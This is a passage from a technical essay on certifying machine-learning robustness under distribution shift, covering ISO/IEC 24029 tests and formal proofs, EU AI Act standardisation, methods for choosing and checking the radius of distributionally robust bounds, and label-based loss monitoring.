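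The clause on datasets recommends that some tests pair each normal example with one that differs only in the condition under test, such as photographs of the same street with and without fog. Any difference in the model's answers is then due to the fog. Other tests compare two separate collections, which are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. If the clear photographs come from one city and the foggy ones from another, a drop in accuracy may be due to the buildings or road signs. The draft requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two collections.

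One of the draft's examples is a poor test of distribution shift. The assessor draws many new datasets at random from the original one, retrains the model on each, and takes the variation in performance as evidence of how well the model copes with changes in the data distribution. But random draws hardly change the distribution compared with a shift such as the one towards night. This procedure measures how much a model depends on the particular examples used to train it.

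Disturbances also occur together. The clause on verification and validation requires the assessor to test each disturbance separately where possible and then to test meaningful combinations. Five disturbances, each absent, mild or strong, can be combined in 243 ways. Testing every combination on 500 labelled photographs would require 121,500 photographs, so in practice someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful.

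### Repeating the tests in use

During operation, the assessor regularly collects data that represent current use and applies the thresholds from the original validation to verify that the system's operating domain is still compatible with the one in which it was validated. The risk assessment determines how often to do this. If the model keeps learning in use, the assessor must test each updated version on both the earlier data distribution and the new one.

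Moving a network to a new chip can also affect its robustness, because engineers may store its numbers less precisely to make it run there. The clause on deployment recommends statistical tests to check that the altered network still meets its thresholds. At a later re-evaluation, the assessor repeats the original validation and documents how the network and the domain have changed since then.

These requirements imply that robustness can lapse. A certificate also needs maintenance, because it holds only for the model version that the assessor tested and only while the deployment distribution stays inside the ambiguity set.

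### Proofs over regions of input

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. ISO (2023) justifies them on the grounds that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The assessor writes an exact model of the network and an exact requirement, and a solver or similar program returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

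One technique, *abstract interpretation*, can compute with ranges instead of single numbers. If a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network multiplies it by 2, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The program carries such ranges through every layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "car" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the network labels every image in the region "car". If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the computed ranges may be wider than the true ones.

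Most such proofs are local. For a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car, the requirement might be that it gives the same label for every rotation of up to five degrees. According to the 2023 standard, the guarantee doesn't extend to other photographs. A global property covers all possible inputs, but the assessor has to describe valid inputs exactly. This is easier for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, than for images.

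A set of local proofs can still support a statement about a distribution. Suppose a program proves, for 9,200 of 10,000 randomly drawn test photographs, that the network gives the right label under any rotation of up to five degrees. At 99% confidence, the system's accuracy is at least about 91% on photographs from the test distribution, even if an adversary rotates each one by up to five degrees. This is a worst-case bound over a set of distributions similar to a type-∞ Wasserstein ball, which limits how far any input can move. The bound covers only rotations, and the 2023 standard doesn't present its local proofs this way.

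The 2023 standard says that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks. It describes the self-attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as the hardest part to verify. For many systems, statistical tests are therefore the only practical choice.

### Status of the standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2 was published in August 2023. ISO's vote on the draft of Part 3 closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue still listed it as a draft International Standard in June. According to ISO (2026), a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, followed by a confirmation vote on a final draft, so the final text may differ from the December 2025 draft. ISO/IEC 4213, the companion document on measuring performance, was also out for a draft vote until 20 October 2026.

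Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. It also asks for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article doesn't define "appropriate" numerically or prescribe a method of proof. Developers look to *harmonised standards* for these details. If the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

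The first standard cited under the Act, EN 18286, doesn't cover robustness. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management.

A European standard on robustness is at a much earlier stage. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the EN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework". In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, Accuracy, and Part 5, Robustness,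 so the two subjects now have separate projects.

The European committee may draw on the ISO series, since it collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2 and its remit includes considering international standards for adoption. Neither fact establishes whether Part 5 will follow the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 or mention worst-case bounds.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the EU institutions agreed in principle on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The committee therefore has just under 16 months between the start of the robustness project and the first deadline.

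### The case for named conditions and its limit

A test in fog has practical advantages over a bound on a ball of distributions. Another laboratory can run the same model on the same photographs and compare the result with the same threshold. If the model fails, engineers also have an idea of what to fix. They can add foggy photographs to the training data, fit a different camera or restrict the car to clear weather. A chi-square radius of 0.32 doesn't correspond to anything a driver could look for on the road, and the worst distribution inside the ball may combine the model's errors in a way that no change of weather would produce.

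Testing also applies to the whole system. ISO accepts that developers may achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as having the system hand control to a human operator when it detects unfamiliar conditions. The assessor then tests how reliably the system detects those conditions. A certificate for the classifier alone would not account for this protection unless its loss function also covered the handover.

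The results don't limit the error under conditions that nobody named. Suppose a driving system passes its tests in rain, in fog and at night, and then meets glare from a low winter sun on a wet road. The test report contains no figure for glare, or for fog thicker than that in the photographs. A reader of the report can't easily tell whether a short list of conditions means that the environment is simple or that the assessor overlooked something. The bottom-up search for field failures and the regular retests reduce this problem, but they find a new condition only after the system has met it.

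The threshold also has to be justified, since engineers applying ISO's criteria can choose different values. "A drop of at most 10 points" is no more self-evident than a radius, but it is easier to discuss because people who know the application can judge whether 10 more mistakes per hundred photographs in fog are acceptable.

A worst-case bound only partly covers conditions that a standard does not name. If the test data contain no glare, a chi-square ball around them excludes glare entirely, and a small Hellinger ball allows it in only a small fraction of photographs.

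## How to choose the radius, or report the radius at which the model fails

A developer who offers a worst-case bound has to defend its radius, much as a developer who follows the ISO draft has to defend the permitted drop in performance. Several methods compute a radius from data, but most of them don't establish how far the deployment distribution may lie from the test distribution, which is what the assessor of a finished model needs to know.

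### Radii that cover sampling error

The most developed theory centres the ball on the sample and makes it just large enough to contain, with a chosen confidence, the distribution that produced the sample. For Wasserstein balls the theory relies on a theorem by Fournier and Guillin, in *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure* (2015). If extreme values are rare enough, the probability that a sample of N points lies farther than ε from its source is at most c₁ exp(−c₂Nε^max(d,2)) for ε up to 1, where d is the number of coordinates in each data point. Chen and Paschalidis set this expression equal to the permitted failure probability α and solve for the radius:

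$$\varepsilon_N(\alpha)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)} .$$

(A second formula covers samples too small to bring ε below 1.) Halving the radius takes four times as much data with one coordinate and 1,024 times as much with ten. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and for the 10,000 test images the factor N^(−1/d) is 0.997, so the radius is 0.3% smaller than for a single image. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of radius to protect a controller against unknown disturbances. In control problems like this one, the dimension also grows with time, because d is the number of state variables multiplied by the number of time steps planned ahead.

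The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown distribution, so Chen and Paschalidis consider the formula impractical and review some that avoid them. One, which they credit to Zhao and Guan, applies when there are finitely many outcomes and no two are farther apart than B:

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N}} .$$

For day, dusk and night photographs, B is two steps, and 10,000 photographs give a radius of 0.049 steps at 95% confidence. That radius is safe for three kinds of photograph, but the formula doesn't hold in general because it ignores the number of outcomes. If there are a million equally likely outcomes, each at distance 1 from every other, a sample of 100 misses at least 999,900 of them. Its distance from the true distribution is therefore at least 0.9999, while the formula gives a radius of 0.24.

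*Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2019) cites a classical large-sample result for f-divergences. If the true and estimated distributions belong to the same family with d parameters, then 2N/f″(1) times the divergence between them approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom when the sample size N is large. The resulting radius is inversely proportional to N, like that of Ben-Tal and colleagues. Ma and colleagues warn that the assumption of a shared family is too strong for real financial data, and that the confidence level may be meaningless if the family is wrong.

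*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2019) avoids the steep dependence on dimension by no longer requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. The ball only has to contain some distribution under which the model parameters that are best for the true distribution are also best.

Estimating a mean shows why this is easier. The sample mean differs from the true mean by some vector. Shifting every data point by that vector gives a distribution with the true mean, and its Wasserstein distance from the sample is the length of the vector. This length shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, even when the true distribution is much farther from the sample.

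For a general model with parameters β, the *profile function* R(β) is the least distance from the sample to a distribution under which the average gradient of the loss at β is zero, the usual condition for β to be optimal. The radius is the 1 − α quantile of R at the true best parameters. Those parameters are unknown, so the method uses the large-sample limit of R and an upper bound on it. In Chen and Paschalidis's recipe for logistic regression, the analyst simulates normal vectors with the same second moments as the inputs, takes the 95th percentile of their lengths, and divides it by √N.

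With 10,000 observations of standardised, uncorrelated features, the radius is 0.035 for 100 features and 0.043 for 3,072 if "length" means the largest coordinate. With ordinary straight-line length, the radius is 0.11 for 100 features and 0.57 for 3,072, so it still depends on the dimension, but far less than in the Fournier–Guillin formula.

Profile inference is a training method that yields a confidence region for the best parameters. Assessing a fixed model requires only a single number, its expected loss, so an even smaller ball is enough. If a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 photographs, its worst-case error rate over a chi-square ball of radius 0.00027 around the sample is 5.36%, which is the usual one-sided 95% upper confidence limit.

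All these radii depend on the sample size, the confidence level and the distribution the sample came from, but not on the deployment distribution. The shift in the photograph example is 0.3 steps, six times the 0.049 above. According to Blanchet and colleagues, a radius for future shift also depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem".

### Calibration on held-out data

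Cross-validation is the usual way to pick a radius in training. It assumes that future data resemble the held-out data, and Chen and Paschalidis note that it can take a lot of computation. Cross-validation doesn't help an assessor, because the model is already fixed and, as explained earlier, held-out data from the test distribution can't confirm a radius. Data held out from a later year or another site would give information about shift.

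Another approach is to use simulation to choose a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution as often as required. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family. They pick many members of the family, generate many samples from each, and measure the Wasserstein distance from each sample to its source. For each member, they find the smallest distance that covers the required share of samples, and they use the largest of these distances as the radius.

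In one paper's example, a city wants to place fire stations, and each of three adjoining districts has between 23% and 43% of the incidents. With 100 recorded incidents and 70% confidence, the radius is 0.319. (The paper's main proposal is to give each district its own limit, which excludes some implausible distributions.) The radius comes from a simulation that compares each sample only with the distribution that produced it, so it covers only sampling error. If ten percentage points of the incidents later moved from the westernmost district to the easternmost, the distribution would move by 0.4, more than the radius. Both the old and the new distribution belong to the assumed family.

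*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses held-out data to adjust both the centre of the ball and the cost of moving an outcome. It starts from a model that forecasts a whole distribution, for example of the number of power outages after a storm. For each held-out case, the method takes the probability that the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If instead half of the values in similar cases fall below 0.3, the true median lies at the model's 30th percentile, and the method moves the model's median there. It shifts all other outcomes by the same rule.

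After this correction, the radius has to cover only the errors from estimating the correction and from using a finite number of simulated outcomes. Zhou and colleagues prove that the required radius shrinks to zero as these errors do. Without the correction, a forecaster with a systematic fault would need a large radius however much data it had. The proof assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one distribution and were not used to fit the forecaster, that outcomes are bounded, and that the relation between context and outcome is fixed. If that relation changes after calibration, the method places a small ball around the old distribution.

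*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a network to predict the radius from current conditions. Guo applies the method to a portfolio of 20 American shares, using daily data from January 2018 to June 2026. One network forecasts the next day's returns, and a second learns a radius that past forecast errors exceeded only 10% of the time in similar conditions. The radius therefore grows in volatile markets and shrinks in calm ones. On the 515 most recent days, held out for testing, it averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data. The portfolios built with the two radii performed about equally well.

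However, the learned radius covered the forecast error on only 75.5% of the test days, against a target of 90%. Guo attributes the gap to the method's emphasis on good decisions and small radii. But two variants, one without the size penalty and one without the fine-tuning for decisions, also covered about 75%, so these parts of the method account for little of the gap. A likely cause is that forecast errors differed between the calibration and test periods.

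Guo suggests further raising the radius until it covers the required share of errors in a separate calibration set. The resulting guarantee holds if the calibration days and the future days are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A lasting change in the market breaks this condition. Guo's radius also measures how far a single day's returns fall from the forecast, whereas a certificate requires the distance between two distributions, which can be much smaller.

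### Distances between past sites and years

An assessor can use past shifts as evidence about future ones. Given data from earlier years, other hospitals or other cameras, the assessor can compute the distance from the test distribution to each source and use a high quantile of those distances as the radius.

If the deployment site and k other sites are random draws from the same population, the deployment site is no more likely than any of the others to be the farthest from the test site. The largest of the k known distances is therefore at least as large as the deployment site's distance with a probability of at least k/(k + 1). That probability is at least 90% with nine other hospitals and at least 95% with 19. If the nine Hellinger distances range from 0.02 to 0.11, the radius is 0.11, and a model with 5% error on the test distribution has a certified worst-case error of 13.8%.

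Few developers have data from 19 sites, and the sites that share data may be unusually similar. Years are harder to treat as exchangeable than sites, because a pandemic or a new law can cause a shift with no precedent in the record. Changes from year to year can also accumulate. The Hellinger and Wasserstein distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so if no year differs from the previous one by more than 0.03, the distribution after three years is at most 0.09 from where it started. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences don't satisfy it, so an assessor can't bound the total change by adding up the yearly ones.

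Each past distance is estimated from samples. Even two samples from the same hospital differ, and in high dimensions the Wasserstein distance between them can be large, for the reasons Fournier and Guillin give. Assessors therefore do better to measure a few recorded quantities, such as the share of patients with each diagnosis or in each age group. Subbaswamy and colleagues in effect set a radius this way when they chose a subsample of 39% to match the test-ordering rate at a second hospital.

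Sometimes the assessor knows where the new data will come from but not how much of it there will be. Chen and Paschalidis prove a formula for this case, although they use it for outliers in training data. If a share q of the data comes from a second source and the rest from the original one, the type-1 Wasserstein distance between the original distribution and the mixture is q times the distance between the two sources. In the photograph example, the distribution of photographs from a site that works only at night is 1.75 steps from the test distribution. If that site supplies at most 10% of the photographs in use, the radius is 0.175 steps.

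Cauchois and colleagues estimate the amount of shift from a single dataset. They slice the data along many directions, such as the brightness of an image. For each direction, they look for the slice above some minimum size in which the model's prediction sets most often miss the correct answer. They then choose the level of robustness from a high quantile of these results over the directions. For the photographs, the darkest fifth has an error rate of 17%, against 5% overall. The Hellinger distance between these two error distributions is 0.14.

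The method assumes that the difference between future and present data will be no larger than the difference between one part of the present data and the whole. That is reasonable if the model will serve a new mix of known users, but not if its inputs will come from a new sensor or involve a new disease.

### Shifts too small for a test to notice

Economists face a similar problem when they want policies that still work if their model of the economy is slightly wrong. In *Robustness* (2008), Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent set the size of the ambiguity set by how hard it would be to tell the alternative models from the original one. They consider a likelihood-ratio test that uses n observations to decide which of two models produced the data. The *detection-error probability* is the average of the rates at which the test picks the second model when the first is true and the first when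 the second is true. It is 50% if the models are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart. Hansen and Sargent regard values of around 10% to 20% as reasonable for the worst-case model.

With the Hellinger distance this rule becomes a formula. The detection-error probability of the best test is half the sum, over all possible samples, of the smaller of the probabilities that the two distributions give to that sample. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. For n independent observations, the sum of those square roots is (1 − H²)ⁿ, so

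$$\text{detection-error probability}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(1-H^2)^n .$$

If the assessor wants the ball to contain every shift with a detection-error probability of at least p, the radius is √(1 − (2p)^(1/n)). The table gives the result for p = 10% and a model with 5% error on the test distribution.

| Labelled observations in use | Radius | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.126 | 15.5% |
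| 1,000 | 0.040 | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 5.8% |

In Hansen and Sargent's setting, the observations are past data, and the set contains the models that might also have produced them. An assessor who instead counts observations made in use can claim that a good test would probably detect any shift large enough to push the error rate above the certificate. The operator can then reduce the radius, and so lower the certificate, by collecting more labelled cases.

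The calculation assumes a likelihood-ratio test with exact knowledge of both distributions and access to the correct labels. In practice, no one knows in advance how the data will change, and labels are often missing, so a monitor can miss shifts well outside these radii. A radius chosen this way also excludes changes that are easy to detect, such as a new camera, so it makes sense only if someone watches for such changes and will stop or retest the system when they occur.

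### Reporting the radius at which the model fails

An assessor can also leave the radius out of the claim. He or she states the highest loss that the application can tolerate and calculates the smallest radius at which the worst case exceeds it, the *failure radius*. If ε is the error rate on the test distribution and τ the tolerated rate, the Hellinger certificate derived earlier gives

$$\rho_{\text{fail}}=\sqrt{1-\cos\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{\tau}-\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big)} .$$

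For a measured error of 5% and a tolerated error of 10%, the two angles are 0.2255 and 0.3218 radians, and the failure radius is 0.068. Changing the shares of two groups from 50/50 to about 60/40 moves the distribution by the same distance.

Allowing for sampling error lowers the failure radius from the estimate of 0.068. With 500 errors in 10,000 photographs, the 99% upper limit on the error rate is 5.53%, which gives a radius of 0.060. With 50 errors in 1,000, the radius at the 99% limit is 0.041. The assessor should report these lower values, since the estimate may be too favourable to the model.

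The table gives the failure radius in four distances, together with the size of the earlier shift in which the share of night photographs tripled.

| Distance | Failure radius | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0.068 | 0.164 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.021 | 0.120 |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 0.317 |
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.200 |

The shift is well beyond the failure radius in every row, yet the model's error rate after the shift was 9.4%, still within the 10% tolerance. No shift within the failure radius can push the error rate above 10%, while some shift beyond it can, though others may not.

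Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) study this quantity in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. They define a system's stability as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that worsens its performance beyond a permitted threshold. For any loss, duality turns the search over distributions into a search over one number:

$$\rho_{\text{fail}}=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\tau-\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda\ell}\big]\Big\}.$$

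The earlier model, with 8% minor mistakes (loss 0.5) and 2% serious ones (loss 1), has an average loss of 0.06. If the tolerated average is 0.12, its failure radius is 0.038. A model with the same average loss that makes only serious mistakes, on 6% of cases, has a failure radius of 0.025. A smaller shift brings the second model to the tolerated average because each of its errors adds more to the average when it becomes more common. Namkoong and colleagues also show that the failure radius is harder to estimate when the permitted degradation is larger, because it then depends more on the highest losses, which are rare in the test data.

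*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) introduces a closely related measure for statistical findings such as the sign of an estimated effect. The s-value is e^(−D), where D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence at which a distribution shift can bring the estimated quantity to zero. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding. To apply it to a model, an assessor can use the tolerated loss minus the expected loss as the quantity. The classifier with 5% error and a tolerance of 10% then has an s-value of 0.98.

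For a plain error rate, this number adds nothing to the test result. Any two models with 5% error have the same failure radius and s-value, because these depend only on ε and τ. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define s-values for shifts in a single variable, which can distinguish such models. If only the mix of day, dusk and night can change, the classifier in the photograph example fails at a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.124, six times the radius for general shifts, and its s-value is 0.88. The earlier shift, at 0.120, lies just inside this radius. A second classifier that errs on 4% of day, 6% of dusk and 18% of night photographs also has 5% error overall, but its s-value for a change in this mix is 0.55. A buyer who expects more night work should prefer the second classifier.

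Supporters of the failure radius can point out that it requires only a tolerated error rate, which people who know the application can judge, just as they can judge the thresholds in the ISO draft. The developer can't make a weak model pass by picking a small radius, and buyers who will use the model in different conditions can use the same report. The developer doesn't forecast those conditions, so a later change in them doesn't make the reported radius false, though it may no longer be large enough.

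The objection is that the radius means little on its own. Ma and colleagues say of radii in general that a manager can't relate a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 to sales or returns, so they translate the radius into a risk that the manager already understands. In their example, a portfolio with a radius of 0.01 has the same protection as one whose chance of a return below −13% can't exceed 2%. Similarly, for a classifier with 5% error, a radius of 0.01 lets the error rate rise as high as 8.4%. Neither translation shows whether a shift of that size is likely.

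Comparing the distance with a familiar change helps, but the impression depends on which change is chosen. A Hellinger distance of 0.068 takes a group from 50% to 60% of the data, which may sound like a lot, or a rare condition from 1% to 3.8%, which many hospitals would regard as normal in winter. The distance can also be expressed as the number of labelled cases needed to detect the shift. By the formula above, the best test has a detection-error probability below 10% after about 350 cases.

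The most useful comparison for a failure radius is a list of past distances measured in the same way. If the failure radius is 0.068, and nine other hospitals lie between 0.02 and 0.11 from the test hospital with four of them beyond 0.068, a buyer can see that the guarantee doesn't cover a good part of the market. The buyer must still judge whether past distances are a guide to future ones, as the developer would have done in choosing a radius, but can now see both the distances and the tolerated loss. The comparison works only if someone can measure these distances from real data, including the data the model meets in use.

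## Checking that deployment data stay inside the set

A certificate limits the loss only if the deployment distribution lies within the radius. Showing that it does requires an *upper* bound on the distance between the test and deployment distributions, and the operator has only samples from each. A lower bound can show that the deployment distribution has left the ball, but not that it is still inside.

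### Estimating a divergence from samples

The simplest method counts how often each outcome occurs in the two samples and puts the frequencies into the formula for the divergence. This works for a short list of outcomes but overestimates the distance when there are many. Suppose two samples of 10,000 photographs come from the same source, so the true distance is zero. If the operator sorts them into day, dusk and night, the measured Hellinger distance is typically about 0.007. With 1,000 equally common categories it is about 0.16, as large as the distance when the share of night photographs tripled. With a million categories the two samples have only about a hundred in common, and the distance is 0.995. Exact photographs almost never repeat, so for raw images it is 1. As noted earlier, a continuous distribution lies at distance 1 from every finite sample because it gives no probability to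 the points in the sample.

For finite lists of outcomes, *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) studies the best achievable accuracy for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with an approach that extends to the Hellinger distance. But no estimator can recover information that the samples lack. Suppose there are a trillion possible photographs, all equally likely in the test distribution, and the deployment site produces only a random half of them, so the Hellinger distance is 0.54. If we draw 10,000 photographs from each source, there will almost certainly be no repeats, and without repeats they look like two samples from one source. Any method that reports a small upper limit on the distance when nothing has changed will therefore usually report a small, incorrect one here too. The certificate at radius 0.54 allows an error rate of 72%, but the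 true rate is still about 5%, because a random half of the photographs contains about the same share of errors as the whole.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is even harder to bound from above. If one deployment input in 10,000 is of a kind the test distribution never produces, the divergence is infinite, yet a sample of 10,000 deployment inputs contains none of that kind 37% of the time. A method whose upper bounds hold with 99% confidence for every pair of distributions must therefore return "infinite" at least 97% of the time from a sample of this size, even when the deployment and test distributions are identical.

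This argument adapts a proof about lower limits from *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018). The paper shows that a high-confidence lower limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, valid for all distributions, will almost never exceed ln N after N samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same ceiling for the case in which both distributions are available only as samples. The ceiling is 9.2 for 10,000 samples, which hardly matters for certificates because their useful radii are far smaller (the failure radius in the earlier example was 0.021). Samples can still show that a deployment distribution has left a ball of that size.

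Estimation becomes feasible if the analyst assumes that the distributions are smooth. Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, start from a formula that, with the scaling of the Hellinger distance used here, reads

$$H^2(Q,P)=\tfrac12\,\sup_{f<1}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\frac{f}{1-f}\Big]\Big\}.$$

A neural network is trained to find the function f that makes the right-hand side largest, with sample averages in place of the expectations. If the densities are smooth enough and the data lie in a bounded region, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension for the Kullback–Leibler, chi-square and squared Hellinger distances. For total variation, the rate worsens with dimension because the best f jumps between two values. The smoothness condition can't be confirmed from the samples, and the random half of a trillion photographs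 violates it. The result also assumes that training finds the best function the network can represent, which it may not.

### Distances between learned features

In the formula above, every f gives a value no larger than the true squared distance. A network that overlooks part of the difference between two distributions therefore understates the distance, apart from sampling error. Comparing a network's features instead of the inputs can also understate the distance. Features are attractive because there are fewer of them, but a network gives the same features to many different inputs, and merging outcomes can't increase an f-divergence. If the features separate night photographs from the rest but not dusk from day, the measured shift in the photograph example is 0.12 instead of 0.16, so a deployment outside a ball of radius 0.15 appears to be inside it.

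A change that the features miss can still raise the model's error rate, because the model's answers depend only on its features, but whether they are right also depends on the labels. Suppose the network gives the same features to an empty unlit road and to an unlit road with a dark lorry on it, and the model answers "clear" to both. If lorries stand on 20% of unlit roads in use, against 2% in the test, the model's error rate on unlit roads rises tenfold. The distribution of features stays the same as long as unlit roads are as common as before. To catch this change, the operator would need labels, so as to compare features and correct answers together.

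### The circularity objection

The worst-case expected loss depends only on how often each loss occurs, so the only distance that matters is the one between the loss distributions. Distances between inputs can be a poor guide to it. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) tested an income-prediction model from California on other parts of the United States. The average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota had shifted by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The Hellinger distances between the loss distributions are 0.02 for DC and 0.09 for South Dakota, but calculating them requires labelled deployment data.

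One objection is that an operator with labelled deployment data can average the losses and doesn't need a bound on them. Without labels, the operator can measure only distances between distributions, which may have little to do with the loss.

Defenders of certificates can answer that the bound is most useful before any deployment data exist. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model has no losses of its own to average, but a bound for a stated radius at least lets it turn a judgement about how different its patients are into a limit on the error rate. This answers the objection that the bound is redundant, but whether the hospital's data stay within that radius remains unchecked until it starts using the model.

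Measuring the distance also doesn't require labels if only the input distribution changes. Weber and colleagues point out that under covariate shift the Hellinger distance between the joint distributions equals the distance between the input distributions, because the probability of each answer given the input is the same in both. Under label shift it equals the distance between the class frequencies. With ten classes, that means estimating ten frequencies, whereas the distance between input distributions is again hard to estimate when the inputs are high-dimensional.

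The earlier evidence from tabular data shows how often the covariate shift assumption fails. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call both assumptions unverifiable. Where covariate shift holds, an operator who can estimate the ratio of new to old probability for each input can reweight the test losses by that ratio to estimate the new average loss directly. The certificate is then useful mainly when the operator can bound the distance but can't estimate the ratio.

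### How many labels a check takes

Checking that a model's error rate is below a bound can take far fewer labels than estimating the rate precisely. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 10% and the true rate in use is 6%. The operator labels 300 randomly chosen cases. If the model got at most 21 wrong, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. A model with a true rate of 6% passes this check about 80% of the time. Estimating its error rate to within one percentage point would take about 2,200 labels.

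The operator can also look at the result after every label, using a method that statisticians call *testing by betting*. The score starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.90, or 1.044, each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, and the operator stops when it reaches 20. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the true rate is r, the tolerated rate τ and the permitted chance of a false confirmation δ, the average number of labels is about

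$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r\ln\frac{r}{\tau}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}}=\frac{3.00}{0.0102}\approx 293 .$$

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a yes/no outcome with probability r and one with probability τ. The number of labels varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 220. The multipliers depend on the operator's guess of 6%. A poor guess can slow or stall the test, but it doesn't make a false confirmation more likely. Confirming a looser bound takes fewer labels. For example, it would take about 118 labels to confirm that the rate is below 12.9%, the certificate for a Hellinger radius of 0.1.

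This reply concedes part of the objection, because the labels confirm the certificate's conclusion but don't test its condition. The operator never uses the distance. The confirmation also covers only the period the cases come from. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that such a test supports claims about the future only if the distribution stays fixed.

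### Monitoring the loss

Labels from the deployment data allow a direct check, so many researchers monitor the loss instead of the distance. An operator who recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every new label will eventually see a false alarm, because each recalculation adds another chance of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas show in a simulation that the false alarm rate soon exceeds the nominal 10%.

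Their own test starts from an upper confidence limit on the model's average loss on the test distribution. After each new label, it computes a lower limit on the average loss in use, with a method whose limits hold simultaneously at all times. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points. If the loss has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ. The loss must be bounded, but the model can be a black box, the data may drift and the labels may arrive late.

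In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received images that were blurred, had zigzag lines drawn over them, or had the digit moved. Only the moved digits consistently reduced accuracy, although people would have little trouble reading them. In another experiment, three levels of fog all visibly changed small photographs, but only the thickest fog consistently reduced accuracy. An operator watching for any change in the inputs would probably have stopped the system in every case.

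When the data drift, this test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. If a model errs on 5% of cases for 1,000 days and on 15% afterwards, the running average doesn't pass 10% for another 1,000 days. Timans and colleagues therefore test whether the expected loss at any one time has exceeded the tolerated level. After each case, they multiply a score by 1 + λ(loss − tolerated loss), where λ is chosen from past losses, and they raise an alarm when the score reaches 1/δ. On satellite images from years after the training data, their test had the shortest detection delay among the methods that controlled false alarms.

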